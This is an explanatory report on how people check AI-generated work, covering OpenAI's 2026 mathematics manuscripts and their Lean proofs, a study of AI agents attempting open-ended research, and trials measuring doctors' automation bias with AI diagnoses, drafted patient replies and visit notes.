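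In September 2026, OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, doesn't match the written paper, as Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

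Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the proofs do differ, the Lean check supports the result but does not verify the paper's argument, which is the version most mathematicians would read and build on.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can check a single important result by hand. OpenAI reports that one of its models disproved a long-standing belief about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten later results. OpenAI staff helped formalise the proofs of these results in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

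On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after attempting about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

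A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error, such as a plus that should be a minus, had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while the Infobae article cited earlier, on the 700 works, credits outside experts.

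The error rate may be higher than 0.4% (three withdrawals out of 722), because nobody had checked all the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the papers that have no Lean proof.

No independent review of the whole collection seems to have appeared since then. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. International Business Times reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

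Unclear writing makes checking slower. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If an expert needed one week per manuscript, checking all 722 would take more than 14 working years. OpenAI estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful consumer service.

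Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first. Readers could then have spent their time judging whether the formal statements were right and the results interesting. For the remaining papers, an expert also has to check every step for mistakes.

In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another prize problem, about the mathematical basis of particle physics. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, Hindustan Times reports. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so outside experts can't check it yet.

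### When no program can judge the result

Research often has no equivalent of a formal statement or a test. A study can run correctly and still ask a trivial question or draw a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined this by giving agents the research questions from two unpublished papers about AI. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' work.

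Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both resulting papers. One received a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept").

One question was how to detect when new data differ from what a certain type of model can handle. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The error is one of inference, like the memo's recommendation of a brand because of growth alone. Nguyen caught it because he had spent months on the same question.

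The authors' judgement could be biased, because they knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. But AI reviewers, which had no stake in that approach, raised many of the same objections, including that the agent had tested only six hand-designed signals. Both papers also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

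Those AI reviews did little to improve the papers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of reconsidering their approach. Kirgis and colleagues note that because both papers were poor, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and later models may do better. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failures weren't limited to one model. The agents didn't hide or misrepresent their experiments, and they supplied a program that reproduced every result. A reader could confirm the numbers by running it, but had to know the subject to see that the conclusion didn't follow from them.

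## How doctors verify AI advice and drafts

Viet Nguyen could draw on months of work when he judged the agent's paper, but a family doctor may have ten minutes with a patient. The doctor has no equivalent of a published judgment or a Lean proof to settle the diagnosis before the patient leaves. A scan or a failed treatment may reveal the right answer weeks later, but the doctor may never learn it if the patient goes elsewhere.

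Doctors have evidence that the model lacks. They can press on a painful abdomen, notice that someone is short of breath, or ask another question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. An AI system drafted a reply suggesting that the drug might require her to adjust her diet. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant, which checking the draft's claims one by one would not have raised.

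An individual doctor also sees too few outcomes to judge how reliable a tool is. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an older, non-generative system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't tell how often the system was wrong.

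### Three tasks and their checks

Generative AI gives doctors diagnostic suggestions, drafts of replies to patients and notes of visits. Each needs a different check:

| Output | What to check it against | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic suggestion | The doctor's own view, formed first | A plausible diagnosis that fits most of the findings |
| Drafted reply to a patient | The patient's message and medical record | A question the draft should have asked |
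| Visit note | What the doctor and patient said and did | Something the note leaves out |

Before reading the model's diagnostic suggestions, a doctor can write down the most likely diagnoses and the one most dangerous to miss. If the model's list differs, the doctor can look for a finding, such as a blood test result, that would distinguish between the competing diagnoses. Asking the model to defend its answer is a poor substitute because it may just give more arguments for it, as GPT-4 did with the consultants.

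A doctor can check a drafted reply against the patient's record, which shows current drugs, allergies and recent results, and against the patient's message, which shows what the patient asked and any symptoms the draft ignored. For a visit note, the best source is a recording or transcript, if the clinic keeps one, and otherwise the doctor's memory. Memory fades over a day of appointments, so it makes sense to check each note before seeing the next patient.

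### What happened when the advice was wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when available evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial that tested 44 doctors in Pakistan for this bias in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

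Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or conventional sources. The researchers offered half the doctors unchanged recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
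|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect reasoning in the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the cases that had them. Only about 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger.

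But the trial had no group working without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice. A doctor who ignored a faulty recommendation and got the case wrong through their own reasoning would show no automation bias, but would still score lower than a colleague who got it right only because of correct advice. The 14-point difference probably combines some harm from wrong advice with some benefit from correct advice, and the trial can't separate them.

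*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included consultations without AI help. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers had chosen difficult cases. In about half the consultations, an AI system listened to the conversation and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the rest, the system produced suggestions but the doctor couldn't see them.

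When the system's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The 17-point difference suggests that some doctors adopted the system's wrong suggestions, but it was not statistically significant. If these estimates are right, about 70% of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have occurred anyway, because the same case can mislead both a model and a doctor.

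Doctors may take bad advice from people as readily as from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. If this is right, automation bias is partly a general problem with taking advice under uncertainty, and hiding that the advice came from a machine would not solve it.

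### Whether experience protects doctors

The published abstract of the trial in Pakistan does not break down results by the doctors' experience. The clearest evidence on the effect of experience comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

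| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no real consequences. The experiment also used images rather than a language model's prose, so accuracy may not drop by the same amount with written advice.

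An AI system's omissions can also mislead doctors. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors. But if the result holds, doctors should be as wary of an AI system's omissions as of its recommendations.

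### When doctors get little from correct advice

Doctors can also fail in the opposite way, by not benefiting from good advice that is available to them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases with conventional resources, and half of them also had GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

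Doctors with GPT-4 evidently gained little of its advantage, but the trial doesn't show that they read correct advice and rejected it. They may have asked poor questions and received poor answers, or settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. Goh and colleagues proposed explanations like these but didn't test them.

Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check AI output affects how much it helps doctors. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist can check a marked region of an image by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor may not be able to tell when the model is right. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier finding that verification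 limits how much time AI can save.

Later trials are more encouraging. In the Spanish simulation, doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it. The improvement in their first choice alone was smaller and could have been due to chance. Consultations with AI also took 10.7% longer. Cusacovich and colleagues mention another randomised trial, in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks.

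The AI group in the Spanish trial had an easier comparison than in 2024, because the doctors without AI couldn't use any outside resources. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is older than the trial, and a smaller version of it. No trial seems to have measured how often doctors reject correct advice from a model released in 2026.

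*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from real clinics by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell them apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed, so the result doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

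Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. He cites Sokol's recommendation, in an opinion article from September 2026, that doctors record why they accepted or rejected AI advice, giving reasons other than the advice itself. A note such as "Accepted because the calf is swollen and the patient flew on Monday" would meet that standard.

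### Errors in drafted replies

Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in such drafts. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

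- a misspelt drug name;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty AI drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty reply without edits. Yet 90% said afterwards that they found the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use.

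Doctors who edit a draft haven't necessarily verified it. If at least 65% of doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unchanged, at least 20% edited the draft and left the error in. They may have improved the tone or shortened a sentence.

The four errors also call for different checks. Comparing the draft with the patient's drug list should expose the misspelt name, and checking current guidance would expose the outdated vaccine advice. To catch the other two, the doctor has to consider what the symptoms might mean. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the reply about the child, which read like ordinary advice about stomach viruses. A doctor who reads the patient's message and thinks of possible causes before opening the draft is more likely to notice what the draft omits.

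The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That is plausible, but the study had only 20 participants and, according to these accounts, no group that wrote replies from scratch. Some doctors might have missed the blood clot even without AI.

### What staff do with drafts in real clinics

In real clinics, doctors and nurses seem to ignore most AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including pilots in which staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the 17.5% pilot, staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If both percentages refer to all drafts, staff sent about one in seven of the drafts they used unchanged or nearly unchanged.

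Clinic staff's low use of drafts may not mean they are much more careful than the doctors in the simulation, who often sent faulty drafts unedited. The simulation asked participants to review all 18 drafts, whereas clinic staff can ignore a poor one and write their own reply. Low use also doesn't show that staff caught the errors in the drafts they kept. Missed errors can be dangerous. Hu and colleagues report a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

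Staff also spend time reviewing drafts they don't use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer records of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The time to answer a message fell by 6.76%, but the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to review.

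Other pilots saved even less time. Hu and colleagues describe one in which doctors spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. In another, the time spent reading and writing didn't change, but staff reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload. A draft can apparently make the work feel easier without making it faster. That is a benefit, but it is also a reason not to estimate time savings from surveys.

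Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and found that AI drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only once doctors edit less than 30% of the text. The team hasn't yet measured how long the editing takes. Adapting models to each doctor's writing style reduced editing by 26%, but doctors may also find it harder to read drafts critically when they sound more like their own writing.

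The way a doctor corrects a draft also affects how much checking it needs afterwards. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and changed others by giving the model instructions. Direct editing was precise; giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors. A doctor who tells a model to "make this shorter" therefore has to reread the whole reply, because the new version may have lost a warning.

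Many of the edits adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. Here again, the doctor has information that the model lacks. For example, a general answer about when to return after surgery may be medically sound but wrong for a hospital that sees every patient the next morning.

### Checking a visit note against the visit

Ambient AI tools draft clinical notes from the audio of appointments. As well as transcribing speech, they have to select what is clinically relevant and leave out only what is safe to omit. *For the record*, a review of such tools, reports that their notes read fluently and score well for organisation and thoroughness. But the notes can contain omissions and inventions serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

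Suppose a patient says she stopped taking her blood pressure tablets a month ago because they made her dizzy. If an AI-drafted note still lists the tablets as current, it matches her old record, so a doctor who checks it only against that record will approve it. The next doctor may then increase a dose she isn't taking. The tool may also miss anything nobody said aloud, such as a swollen ankle the doctor examined.

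Before reading the draft, a doctor can list the main complaint, the important findings, any change of treatment and the follow-up plan, then check that the draft omits none of them. The doctor then has to look for additions, such as "no chest pain" when nobody asked about chest pain. Nobody seems to have measured how many more errors doctors find by checking notes in this order.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians modified the drafts substantially. They often revised names, drug doses and details of tests or procedures, all of which can alter the clinical meaning. They also turned long paragraphs into lists, moved information to the right section, and deleted repeated or irrelevant text. An edit does not necessarily mean the draft contained an error, since some edits may correct invented content while others may add something the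 doctor remembered later. Edit counts also miss any errors that clinicians left unchanged.

Doctors' edits may not improve an AI-drafted note much. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care doctors reviewed notes and patient messages from g-AMIE, an experimental AI system, after simulated consultations. They accepted its messages, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They often edited the notes, especially the treatment plan, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of the diagnoses or plans.

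The same doctors also reviewed messages written by people. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit 45% of the AI system's messages, about 42% of those by other primary care doctors, and 55% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A high editing rate may therefore reflect how doctors review any colleague's work as much as it reflects the AI. It would be useful to plant errors in visit notes, as Biro and colleagues did with messages, and count how many of them doctors find.

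### Forming a view first

Writing down a diagnosis before seeing the model's is the most natural defence against automation bias, because it preserves the doctor's own evidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows what it could achieve. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases and a model in 85%, and their errors are independent. At least one of them then has the right answer in

1 − 0.30 × 0.15 = 95.5% of cases.

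A doctor who always keeps their first view scores 70%, and one who always defers to the model scores 85%. To score higher, a doctor has to work out who is right when the two disagree. The Spanish simulation suggests that the possible gain is smaller in practice, because doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis as the model on their own.

The research doesn't yet show how much of this gain doctors achieve. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2025 study by Goh, Bunning and colleagues, doctors could revise their decisions after seeing GPT-4's advice. All 50 doctors answered questions about a video of a patient with chest pain before receiving the advice, according to the 2023 preprint, *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*. Because no group saw the advice first, the study can't show whether deciding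 first protects against errors.

Doctors who record their own answer before seeing the AI's advice can at least see what they changed afterwards. But comparing the two answers takes knowledge that medical students may not have, and *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) notes that there is little research on automation bias early in their training. Practising doctors know more, but they could stick to their first answer even when the AI's advice is right.

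The method also depends on doctors keeping their unaided skills. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel. Their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely. This is an early warning that doctors may be losing skill, but the study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall.

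### Warnings, training and second readers

Combining a warning with a second opinion has the best measured effect so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this combination with 72 doctors trained in AI. All the doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six cases again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three models of different families.

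The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. This gain was on a newer model, and even the lower end may be worth having. But the doctors received both kinds of warning at once, so the trial can't show which one worked. The average also doesn't show whether a red or amber light made them reject any sound advice.

Unlike a general warning, the traffic light gave doctors information about each case, so it is closer to a second reader or to the highlighting that Accenture tested. Its value depends on the three models detecting the error, and errors that researchers insert deliberately may be easier for other models to detect than a mistake they all tend to make. If the models share a mistake, a green light could do harm. A useful next trial would leave the models' own errors in place and count how often the light is wrong.

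Some evidence from outside medicine supports general warnings about AI errors. In three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples by their proportion of dark or light cells, an invented rule that anyone could learn from the instructions. Warning them made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Because the task was so simple, the result is weak evidence of how warnings would affect a doctor weighing a full medical history.

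Explanations have helped less. In an older imaging study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with biased AI predictions and 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. An explanation can help a doctor who has time to check it against the patient's condition, but a persuasive one may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

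Nobody yet knows how much training helps. All the doctors in both trials by Qazi and colleagues had received it, as had the 60 in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Sánchez notes that the 2025 trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training didn't prevent the effect but not whether training reduced it. A trial could settle this by training half the doctors and giving everyone the same mixture of sound and faulty advice.

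Researchers are also developing automated systems that give patient messages a second check. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a system that looks up local context and then checks drafts for a list of known error types. It flagged 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians had used, against a comparison rate of 0.69. This suggests that clinicians tend to choose better drafts, but it doesn't measure whether showing them the flags would help them catch more errors.

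The researchers consider omissions notoriously hard to catch, because a busy clinician has to go beyond answering the message and apply another framework or checklist. A second reader could prompt that step with a question. For the woman with nausea, asking "Could she be pregnant?" would be more useful than just flagging the draft.
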